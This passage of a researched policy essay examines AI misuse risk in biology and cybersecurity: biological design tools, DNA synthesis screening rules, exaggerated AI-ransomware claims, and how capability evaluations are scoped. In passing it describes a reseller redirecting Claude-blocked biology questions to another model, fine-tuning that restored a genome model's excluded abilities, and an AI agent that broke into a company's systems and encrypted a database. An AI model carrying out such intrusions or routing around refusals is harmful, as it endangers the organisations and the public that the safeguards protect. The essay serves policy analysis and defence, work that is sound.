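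These scientists already had much of the composite pipeline that the novices in Boston lacked. Some had high-security laboratories, and the second researcher's group probably had virus samples. Claude saved them time on reading, analysis and paperwork. None of the trials measured how much that saved time helps a trained team over a year, and the chat records can't show what would have happened without Claude.

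Filters seem to have been useful but limited. They pushed one researcher onto weaker models, but the operator in the first case sent the blocked questions elsewhere. They were poorly suited to the toxin research, because the text of a request does not show what the user means to do with the answer. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to verified users. Verification would help against strangers using false names, but less against a real scientist at a real institute whose purpose is in doubt.

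## Biological design tools and the screening of DNA orders

The novices in Boston and the scientists in Anthropic's report used language models, which learn mostly from text. Many biologists also use *biological design tools*, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or sequences.

A detergent company might want an enzyme that keeps working in hot water. A chatbot can explain why heat damages enzymes, summarise the research and suggest software to try. A design tool takes the enzyme's sequence, the string of letters that represents its building blocks, and returns altered sequences ranked by how stable they are likely to be. It usually gives no explanation, and somebody still has to make the enzyme and test it in a wash.

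### Why testing either one alone can mislead

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that this safeguard transfers poorly to models that work on biological sequences. Users don't state their purpose to these models in conversation, so there is no dangerous request for the model to refuse. Most of the protection has to come from outside the model, for example through limits on who can use it.

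*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than help unskilled people.

Design tools have been hard to use, which gave some protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its input correctly, write small programs and interpret technical output. A language model can help with all of these tasks without advancing biology.

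Suppose evaluators test a biological design tool and a language model separately. One team gives beginners the design tool, and they can't get it to run. Another team asks the language model to design a molecule unaided and gets mediocre results. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would apply to a beginner whose language model operates the design tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the combination may create capabilities "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation".

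Chan and colleagues allow for this in their risk ratings. They class protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but raise the rating if the user can also obtain synthetic DNA or if software carries out the experiments. They offer these ratings as a rough guide and have not validated them as a score.

### How many tools there are

In 2025 RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of biological AI tools. Chan and colleagues give its total as 1,107 tools across 76 countries, while *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by RAND Europe researcher Zakaria (2026), gives 1,131. The field is growing fast, with almost as many tools released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

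The index team selected 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated each one on its potential for misuse, its maturity and its availability.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, and 47 of the 57 tools overall had at least one open component. The figure for red tools partly reflects the rating method, which took availability into account. If two tools could do the same things, the open one was more likely to be rated red.

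The index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers apparently weren't keeping the more dangerous tools to themselves. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological models and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

A red rating is a judgement about one component, made without testing the whole pipeline, so it doesn't mean that someone could cause an outbreak with that tool. It also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static, and describes a planned website to track new tools as they emerge.

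### Language models that operate design tools

Developers are adding chat interfaces to biological software so that users can describe a task in ordinary language. Little research has examined how much more accessible this makes the tools, and it is unclear whether beginners or experts benefit more.

A few groups have begun to test the combination. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) examined seven agents built on language models. The agents could choose biological tools and start using them, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. The team recommended testing separately whether agents can also produce good designs.

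*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 30 design tasks with hazardous aims. Each model first answered unaided, then had access to biological tools and up to four rounds to revise its answer.

The team looked up the models' proposals in other scientists' measurements of the effects of nearly 190,000 small changes to proteins, rather than making the designs. About one proposal in six had no measurement, so software estimated its effect. The score is the number of standard deviations by which a proposal exceeds the average measured change, so picking changes at random would score about zero.

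The average score rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 with them. If the measurements followed a bell curve, that would be like moving from the 64th percentile to the 68th. The share of proposals that fell among the riskiest tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with 10% for random picks.

Wang and colleagues say that the tools significantly amplify the risk. The average gain looks modest to an outsider, and the models reached about three-quarters of the final score without any tools. But the team set the models to low reasoning effort where it could, so a determined user might get more from the same combination.

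The tools may not account for the whole increase, because the models also had more chances to revise. The team tested models that revised without tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects. Models that started with low scores tended to improve more, and two of the 15 ended with slightly lower scores. An evaluator who tested a model only with tools, or only without them, could therefore be wrong in either direction.

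The measurements are also public, so some of them might have been in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues argue that the models did more than repeat memorised answers.

Even a perfect score would show only that a change ranks high on a property once measured in a laboratory. The change might not have the same effect in a living organism, the organism might not be dangerous overall, and the user might not be able to make it. Most beginners fail at that last step, as the Boston trial showed.

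Experts can sometimes make AI designs work in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who used two genome-design models to create 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that combines language-model agents with design functions and helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. These demonstrations, by scientists with proper laboratories, don't measure uplift, but they make it hard to dismiss AI designs as purely theoretical. Chan and colleagues add that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation.

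### DNA suppliers as a point of control

A digital design has no biological effect until somebody makes it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to a combination of frontier models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, each useful by itself. The manufacturing is often an ordinary purchase in which a laboratory sends a sequence to a company and receives the DNA by post.

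Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order before filling it. Screening software compares the sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous germs and toxins, and staff verify who the customer is. Vaccine researchers order such sequences too, so a match doesn't prove bad intent. A person has to decide whether to fill the order, ask questions or report it.

The same check applies to a DNA order whether the customer got the sequence from a frontier model, a design tool or a textbook. Like the phone carrier in the Biden robocall case, a DNA supplier is an ordinary business that can stop a scheme without knowing which AI model was involved.

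Companies began screening DNA orders long before chatbots became a concern. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. In 2025 researchers found that such software missed some AI-designed sequences and that updated versions did substantially better.

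Screening DNA orders is less effective against scientists who already work with dangerous germs, and some of the scientists in Anthropic's report may have done such work. Each of the other possible controls also has a weakness.

| Component | Possible control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Refusals, filters and monitoring of the tools it uses | Users can move to a model with weaker safeguards |
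| Design tool | Restricted access, or training data without dangerous viruses | Developers can't recall an open tool |
| DNA supplier | Screening of orders and customers | Some suppliers have no duty to screen |
| Benchtop DNA synthesiser | Screening built into the machine | No outside supplier sees the order |
| Laboratory | Human approval before risky steps | Controls on automated work are still weak |

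The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends several layers of defence because excluding data can be partly undone and language models can help both experts and non-experts misuse biological models.

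Restricting access can also hinder scientists who use openly released tools and data to find cures. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that these open releases, from universities and research institutes, are the greater concern because many companies already keep their tools and data private. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that she wants tiered access, which would reserve the data most relevant to misuse for legitimate scientists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has proposed a similar system of "managed access" for the tools.

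### The lower compute threshold for biology

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI tried to address both AI models and DNA purchases. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also led to federal rules on DNA purchases in 2024.

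The separate threshold was useful because biological models are usually much smaller than frontier language models. ESM3, a large protein model announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developer. That is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one, so the general threshold alone would have missed it.

Even the lower figure could have missed many tools that matter. Regulators use computing power as a threshold for chatbots because it predicts fairly well what a chatbot can do. GovAI considers it an open question whether it does the same for biological tools. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and open data.

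The order also applied its thresholds to each model separately. A small design tool and a medium-sized language model could both have stayed below their thresholds, however capable they were together. Lowering the thresholds further would have covered more tools, including many harmless ones, but still would not have measured what the tools could do together.

The biological threshold lasted less than 15 months, ending when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also use computing power to decide which models to regulate, but neither law, as enacted, set a separate lower threshold for biology.

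Federal policy then concentrated on research and DNA purchases. A May 2025 order restricted "gain-of-function" research, which gives germs new or stronger abilities. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) notes in its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the order also told agencies to revise or replace the purchasing rules.

In July 2026 the US government barred federal support for defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research and set up risk-based oversight for other work. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the head of the National Institutes of Health said researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for evaluating and reporting risky work. The policy is broader than a compute threshold because it applies to the research itself and treats AI as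 one of several risks to monitor. But it has little power over people who work outside recognised institutions.

### Screening rules in late 2026

The new rules on DNA purchases came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the 2025 order. Once they take full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research may buy synthetic DNA or RNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers.

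NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a system verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines generally have to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.

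The largest change from 2024 may be in who checks suppliers. Under the old rules, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. NIST will now set standards and test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

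The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI also points out that a later administration could rewrite the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding.

Support for closing the gap is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

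Some of the signatories stand to benefit from mandatory screening. It puts the work on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, and suppliers that already screen would no longer have to compete with cheaper rivals that don't. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the problems to guard against.

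Congress has several bills to work from. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the think tank AEI, describes one by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and tests in which experts try to defeat the system. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the best parts of the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in the new session.

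A law of that kind could also have effects abroad. Hopkins expects that if suppliers have to screen orders to sell in the United States, many foreign companies may start screening without any treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules.

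## What the cases share, and why assessments settle on one technique

DNA screening is one of several measures against AI misuse that target something other than the best-known technique. The table compares seven cases. Most of the limiting steps it lists are inferred from costs, delays and failures, because they are rarely stated in the records.

| Case | Technique named | Other components | Limiting step | Where an intervention worked | Strength of evidence |
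|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | GANs | Other image models, payment services, advertising, app stores | Once making the image, now probably finding customers and getting paid | Safeguards on Grok; removal from app stores | Strong on how the trade works, weaker on what limits it |
| 2024 elections | Deepfakes | Edited clips, bare assertions, phone carriers | Reaching people inclined to believe the message | Stricter customer checks at one phone carrier | Several counts agree, but all miss unrecognised fakes |
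| Impersonation fraud | Deepfake video and voices | Emails, paid workers, mule accounts | Winning trust, then keeping the money | Fast recovery of transfers | Good on single cases, poor on how common they are |
| AI-run intrusions | AI that invents new attacks | Agent frameworks, public hacking tools, stolen passwords | Building the framework, until free ones appeared | Bans stopped one group's use of Claude; basic security could stop most attacks | Good on what happened, weak on uplift |
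| Software flaws | AI that finds unknown flaws | Exploits, stolen logins, slow repairs | Expertise for attackers; checking and fixing for defenders | Fixes by software makers; perhaps restricted access | Strong on the capability, thin on criminal use |
| Language models in biology | Expert knowledge for novices | Laboratory, materials, practical skill | Laboratory work and poor choices of materials | No known attack to stop; filters hindered some researchers | Controlled trials, mostly of older models |
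| Biological design tools | Models above a computing threshold | Language models, DNA suppliers, laboratories | Probably making and testing the design | None shown; DNA screening is the main candidate | Computer tests and expert ratings |

In each of the first four cases, all of them documented misuse, the technique that lawmakers, forecasters or the press had named was at most part of the cause. Nudify sites don't need GANs, most of the election falsehoods catalogued in 2024 used no AI, and Arup's attackers probably played a recording. A language model was central to the network intrusions, but mainly because it could run ordinary tools.

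Assessors were usually right that the capability existed, but they more often misjudged what else the harm required. An assessment could also be right at first and wrong later because the step that limited the harm changed, as it did with fake nudes and agent frameworks.

Flaw discovery is an exception because this famous capability can help attackers even when an organisation has installed every available fix. The biology case can't confirm the pattern because nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to help from AI, and the step that stopped novices in Boston may not be the one that has stopped real attackers.

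Ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment, followed a similar course before language models existed. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, attributes ransomware's rise in the late 2010s to changes in business rather than technology. Criminals began attacking organisations that could afford larger ransoms, divided the work among specialists and collected payment in cryptocurrency. Many of the technical elements had already been common in banking malware for nearly a decade.

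The commentary also argues that flaws found by Mythos are unlikely to help these gangs much, because they already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the Cl0p gang used a flaw in the program MOVEit to take data from more than a thousand victims, it seems to have struggled to manage them all. The argument is persuasive for gangs that will extort anyone, but it doesn't apply to a spy who wants to get into one well-defended ministry. MOVEit is also an awkward example, because it was a zero-day that gave Cl0p all those victims at once.

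### The stories that come to mind

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, because words that begin with a letter such as K are easier to think of than words that have it third.

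In another of their experiments, people estimated how many different committees they could form from a group of ten people. For committees of five, the answer is 252. The median guess was well below the correct number for every committee size tested except committees of two. Someone who can name ten ordinary tools may similarly underestimate how many schemes those tools allow.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that, for complicated events, "only the simplest and most available scenarios are likely to be considered", and that one compelling story makes others harder to imagine. They offered this as speculation and did not test it on threats, but it describes how someone could think carefully about a deepfake of a president and never consider a phone carrier.

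Bruce Schneier calls dangers of this kind "movie-plot" threats. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), he complained that American officials were defending against particular plots that sounded like films, such as shoe bombs and subway attacks. Such a defence "only works if we guess right". If a government spends billions on subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money, and protecting subways may lead terrorists to choose buses instead. He wanted more spending on investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is.

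The elections fit this explanation best. The fake audio in Slovakia made a memorable story, and people described the election as the first swung by deepfakes. Simon and Altay quote two researchers who call that account "reductive" because it leaves out the distrust and pro-Russian feeling that made voters receptive. Daepp and colleagues likewise identify social context as a key limit on whether political fakes reach an audience. Less dramatic evidence came from India, where, according to Simon and Altay, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages.

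Vividness explains the IOGAN Act less well, because the Act left out fake pornography of famous women, which is vivid. Perhaps legislators found a forged speech by a president easier to imagine as a national problem. If so, the story that comes to mind varies from person to person, which makes the explanation hard to test.

### Tests that fit inside a computer

A single model is convenient to test because an evaluator can put the same questions to every new version and compare the scores. Nobody can test a fraud this way when it depends on how a nervous accountant reacts and on a borrowed bank account.

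A trial with people also takes too long. New models came out while the Boston laboratory trial was running, and a company that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model will use a benchmark instead.

If convenience affects what evaluators test, we would expect them to test long chains where every step runs in software and leave gaps where a chain involves people or physical materials. Their tests roughly fit this pattern. The long intrusion that Mythos Preview completed was a simulation, and the UK AI Security Institute's staged fraud test used only text. Public trials of biological planning on computers have used newer models than public trials with novices in a laboratory.

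This explains a good deal about developers' safety tests but very little about the election forecasts, which involved no benchmark. It also can't explain every gap in cybersecurity evaluations. A computer can simulate scouting a target and avoiding detection, yet Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators gave both little attention.

### What a law can name

A law that imposes duties has to specify what it covers and who must obey. Both are easy to specify when the law covers a single model and its developer. The 2023 executive order on AI is the clearest example, because a developer can estimate how much computing a model took to train and compare that with the order's threshold. No comparable number describes a language model, a design tool and a DNA order used together.

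But the object doesn't have to be a model. In the IOGAN Act, the U.S. Congress left the broad phrase "manipulated or synthesized content" undefined. The phrase was still usable for a research programme because scientists face no criminal penalty for misreading the terms of a grant. When Congress created a crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it defined the image and left the technique open. Telephone regulators fined a man for a false caller number, and the new federal rules on DNA apply to orders above a certain length.

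The need for a responsible party seems to be the stronger influence. A phone carrier can lose its licence, and a university can lose its federal grants. A person who downloads an image model and advertises through throwaway accounts has neither, so the law tends to regulate the companies that person relies on. This favours regulating large AI developers, but it favours regulating carriers, payment companies and DNA suppliers just as much.

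### Looking after one's own part

Schneier noticed that officials in charge of some tunnels had turned off mobile phone service in them after terrorists used phones in London. If a bomb then went off in a different tunnel, those officials would still have done their job, so the decision made sense for each of them even though it did little to protect the country.

AI developers are in a similar position. A company can retrain its model, filter requests and ban accounts, but it can't change how a bank approves transfers. In the dating-app business, Anthropic could read the messages but not see the payments. When Anthropic blocked a biology researcher's questions, the reseller sent them to another company's model. In both cases, a safety test of Claude would have covered the part Anthropic controlled.

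The limits of a company's control are probably the best explanation of why its policies concentrate on its own model. But wider control doesn't necessarily produce a wider assessment. The corporate group behind Grok controlled nearly the whole pipeline, and users could still publish sexualised edits of strangers for weeks. A company with a narrow responsibility can also investigate broadly. Anthropic's threat reports covered stolen access keys, public frameworks and other companies' models. Nor does control explain why the journalists and forecasters named one technique, since they controlled none of these things.

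### Who gains from a dramatic claim

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from MIT's Sloan business school, attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

The figure of 2,272 attacks is exactly the total they recorded for eight criminal groups they had labelled as users of AI. They counted every attack by these groups, whatever tools it involved, so the figure is not a count of attacks in which they found AI.

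Some of the labels were also poorly supported. For Akira, which accounted for 314 of the attacks, they cited a page whose title is a prediction about AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period they studied. FunkSec is the only group for which they cited a page with a title describing the group itself as AI-powered, and it accounted for 74 attacks, under 3% of the total. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but those programs spread by themselves in 2017 as computer worms have done for decades, which needed no AI.

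Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that the company was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* repeated the statistic, and Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it "isn't theoretical".

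Security researchers then read the paper's method, and Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's first report on AI-run spying, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". MIT Sloan took it down and posted a note that it was being updated, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals were using more AI and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places.

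Beaumont also said it was untrue that almost every major gang used AI. Some did. RUSI describes leaked messages in which members of BlackBasta, one of the eight groups, discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, fixing code and checking stolen email addresses. A gang can do this while its attacks work much as they did before, so the number of gangs using AI is a poor measure of what AI contributes.

The other claim concerns PromptLock, which the antivirus company ESET (2025) announced on 27 August 2025 as its discovery of the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used an open-weight language model to write malicious code as it ran. ESET called it a proof of concept from the start, and ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) states that nobody had seen it in a real attack. That qualification got less attention than the claim that it was the first. For example, TechRadar's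 *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* promised to explain "why we should all be worried".

NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that PromptLock was a research project at New York University. During final tests, the team uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, and ESET found it there without knowing its origin. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the work, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that coverage spread widely because people presented the program as "in the wild", meaning in criminal use. He thought the upload had been lucky.

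ESET added a correction on 3 September but stood by its claim to have found the first known case. The claim is defensible if ransomware means a program capable of extortion, though no criminal had used this one. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) handled the distinction between capability and use better by recording the prototype as a hazard, something that might cause harm, rather than an incident.

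Both episodes show how several organisations can benefit from publicising an exaggeration. A security company gets attention, a university gets coverage, and a news site gets one story from the claim and another when it is discredited. But the episodes are notable because someone caught the exaggeration, so they don't show how often this happens. Commercial interests also don't always favour alarm. SC Media UK quotes Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, who called the headlines about AI ransomware "mostly hyperbole".

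The danger is real even when a claim about it has to be corrected. In the same month as the PromptLock announcement, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an attack in which a language-model agent broke into a company's systems and encrypted a database. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* explains that a person still chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first password.

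The JadePuffer agent managed the parts of the attack that sounded futuristic, but it also apparently failed to collect the ransom. The Bitcoin address in its ransom note seems to have been one that online tutorials use as an example, and the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying.

### The case for a narrow focus

Concentrating on one technique can be right even when people settled on it for bad reasons. The best argument for it is that a rare catastrophe can outweigh many smaller harms. When forecasters imagined a trial in which AI greatly helped novices in the laboratory, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 rose by half a percentage point. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion in damage, that increase would add $5 billion to the expected loss for that year, nearly 200 times the Arup theft. The estimates are guesses, but they would have to be wrong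 by a large factor to change the comparison.

Incident records also underrepresent this kind of danger. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study which found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the largest worth worrying about. Anyone who plans only from documented AI misuse will make the same mistake, because the records will include many nudify sites but no pandemics until one happens.

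This argument is strongest for the two biology cases. It applies to some extent to software flaws, because one flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of organisations, but it is weak for GANs and election deepfakes. Even in biology, it shows which outcome deserves attention but not which component to work on, since someone who fears a pandemic above everything has as much reason to care about DNA orders as about chatbots.

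A leading model can also serve as a warning, because a cheap one will probably be able to do the same things before long. The intrusions support this well, since GTG-1002's methods spread to students and a lone activist within about a year. PromptLock is also a decent example, since JadePuffer followed it eleven months later.

The flaw discovery case shows how such a warning can help when somebody acts on it. Anthropic tested one capability of one model, saw a large jump in it, and held the model back while software makers repaired their programs. A broad survey of criminal methods in early 2026 would have found stolen passwords and might have missed the jump. But testing a leading model gives no warning of harm that older tools already cause, as in the nudify trade.

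Finally, there are far fewer frontier developers than nudify websites or biological AI tools, and a government can write to them. The Grok case shows how quickly a safeguard can work when one company is responsible, and the restrictions on Mythos Preview show that a developer can limit access to a capability before anyone else has it.

The advantage shrinks once users have alternatives, as the Ohio man convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. Like the AI industry, the phone and payment industries in these pipelines are concentrated. A country has a limited number of phone carriers and major payment companies, and they don't become obsolete when a new open-weight model appears.

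### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Limiting steps are much easier to identify once a scheme has succeeded or failed. Schneier pointed out that if terrorists attack a chemical plant, the public will demand to know why nobody protected chemical plants, and won't accept that officials didn't know the target. It would be just as unfair to blame forecasters in January 2024 for not knowing how that year's elections would turn out, since they had recently watched Slovakia's election and had no counts to consult.

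Predictions are better evidence than explanations given afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about the 2024 elections and the NCSC's about network intrusions both held up fairly well, which gives some support to the idea that ordinary components matter. But many other forecasts failed, including the virologists' about the Boston trial, and a reader looking back can always find some that came true.

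The choice of cases creates a similar problem. Investigators can trace payments, phone calls and stolen passwords, so the best-documented schemes are likely to be ones with many ordinary parts. A spy who used a flaw found by AI and left no trace would not appear in the table. The Arup fraud and the Biden robocall are famous because something unusual happened in them, so neither is typical of fraud or electioneering.

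Composite pipelines are also too easy to find, because almost any crime involves several tools. A poisoner who uses a unique toxin may also need a postage stamp, but that doesn't make the toxin unimportant. A stricter test is whether the harm would have happened without the best-known component. The robocall could easily have gone ahead with a human mimic, but the answer for the Arup theft is uncertain. The nudify trade could do without GANs, but it could hardly serve millions of visits a month without an AI image model. The lone activist with 42 targets would probably have had far fewer without a language model.

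## How to set the scope of a capability evaluation

To check that guess about the activist, an evaluator would have to decide what tools to provide, who should take the activist's place, what to compare the result with and how much of the campaign to include. These choices of system, user, comparison and steps make up the *evaluation scope* of a capability evaluation. Two careful teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they chose different scopes.

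### Four choices

The unit under test can be a model alone, a model with tools, several models, or a whole task, including the people and businesses that do the rest of the work. A narrow unit leaves out whatever the other components add. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Jones and colleagues, found that testing models one at a time can overlook misuse that becomes possible when someone uses them together.

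Even for a single model, a published score applies to one version with one budget, meaning the amount of text the model can read and write while it works. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes simulated intrusions in which the UK AI Security Institute varied this budget. A tenfold increase improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from the institute, reports that an early version of Mythos Preview finished the institute's 32-step intrusion in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six.

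Many assessments never specify the user, meaning the person whose abilities the evaluator has in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run a test, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial so that they can't decide afterwards what the trial was about. Testing only beginners, as in the Boston laboratory trial, doesn't show what a trained team might gain, and testing without human users leaves out the mistakes people make when they act on a model's advice.

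Whether a test can measure uplift depends on what it compares the model with. Goldstein and Sastry propose that evaluators compare an AI system with other methods, including people working without it. If an evaluator compares a model only with the internet, the result won't show whether a hired specialist or an ordinary program would have done as well.

A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can also miss a gradual change. Suppose a ten-point rise in success would worry the developer, and each of five releases adds four points. No single release causes alarm, although the total rise is 20 points. The alternatives to the developer's model also change. In its 2025 cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found open-weight models six to ten months behind the best models, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. A capability that only a closed model offers now may therefore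 be free to download within a year.

The steps are the parts of the pipeline that the test includes. The AI Security Institute pointed out in April 2026 that even expert-level hacking puzzles test skills one at a time, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. Mythos Preview had just solved 73% of those puzzles but completed a 32-step intrusion only three times in ten.

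Short tests still help explain why a model failed a longer one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses both kinds. It uses hacking puzzles to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker, and 32 simulated environments to see whether a model could run an attack by itself. In the puzzles, models tended to succeed at the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from an error. A team that ran only full attacks might have seen models fail without learning this.

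A narrow scope weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If a bare model can break into a test network, it presumably can with better tools too, but a bare model that fails might succeed with those tools. The threat-actor taxonomy quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

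### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the researchers who reviewed the 78 election deepfakes, think the usual choice of unit is mistaken. Their essay of March 2024, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. Its argument has four parts:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how somebody uses it. A phishing email can read exactly like a normal message about a deadline, and the danger is in the attached file or the linked page.
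2. The model usually can't see that use. An attacker can ask for the email without mentioning the file.
3. A model without this information can't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it will either help some criminals or turn away many honest users. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, it would have to stop writing emails.
4. Nobody can therefore establish that a model is safe from misuse by examining the model alone, and most defences have to be somewhere else. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

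Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. They cite research finding that misleading but true material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise accurate news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later.

They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also listed fake sexual images of adults at first, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person pictured consented. They still think blocking all nudes is worthwhile for a developer, because society loses much less from that than from a ban on writing emails.

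That correction reveals a gap between the third and fourth parts of the argument. A model that lacks context will block some legitimate uses, but its refusals can still be a good defence if those uses have little value. How far to rely on the model therefore depends on how much is lost in each case, which the general argument can't determine.

The second part also fits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot that writes an email may have no information about what the email is for, but an agent that breaks into a company has to examine the company's network. The agent may still be unable to tell whether the owner has authorised a security test. Developers can also review everything an account has done instead of judging each request separately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such monitoring is much easier than building good judgement into a model.

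A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the product around it or the place where people use it. It objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and training models for safety are useful, so the two sides disagree mostly about how many dangers resemble the phishing email.

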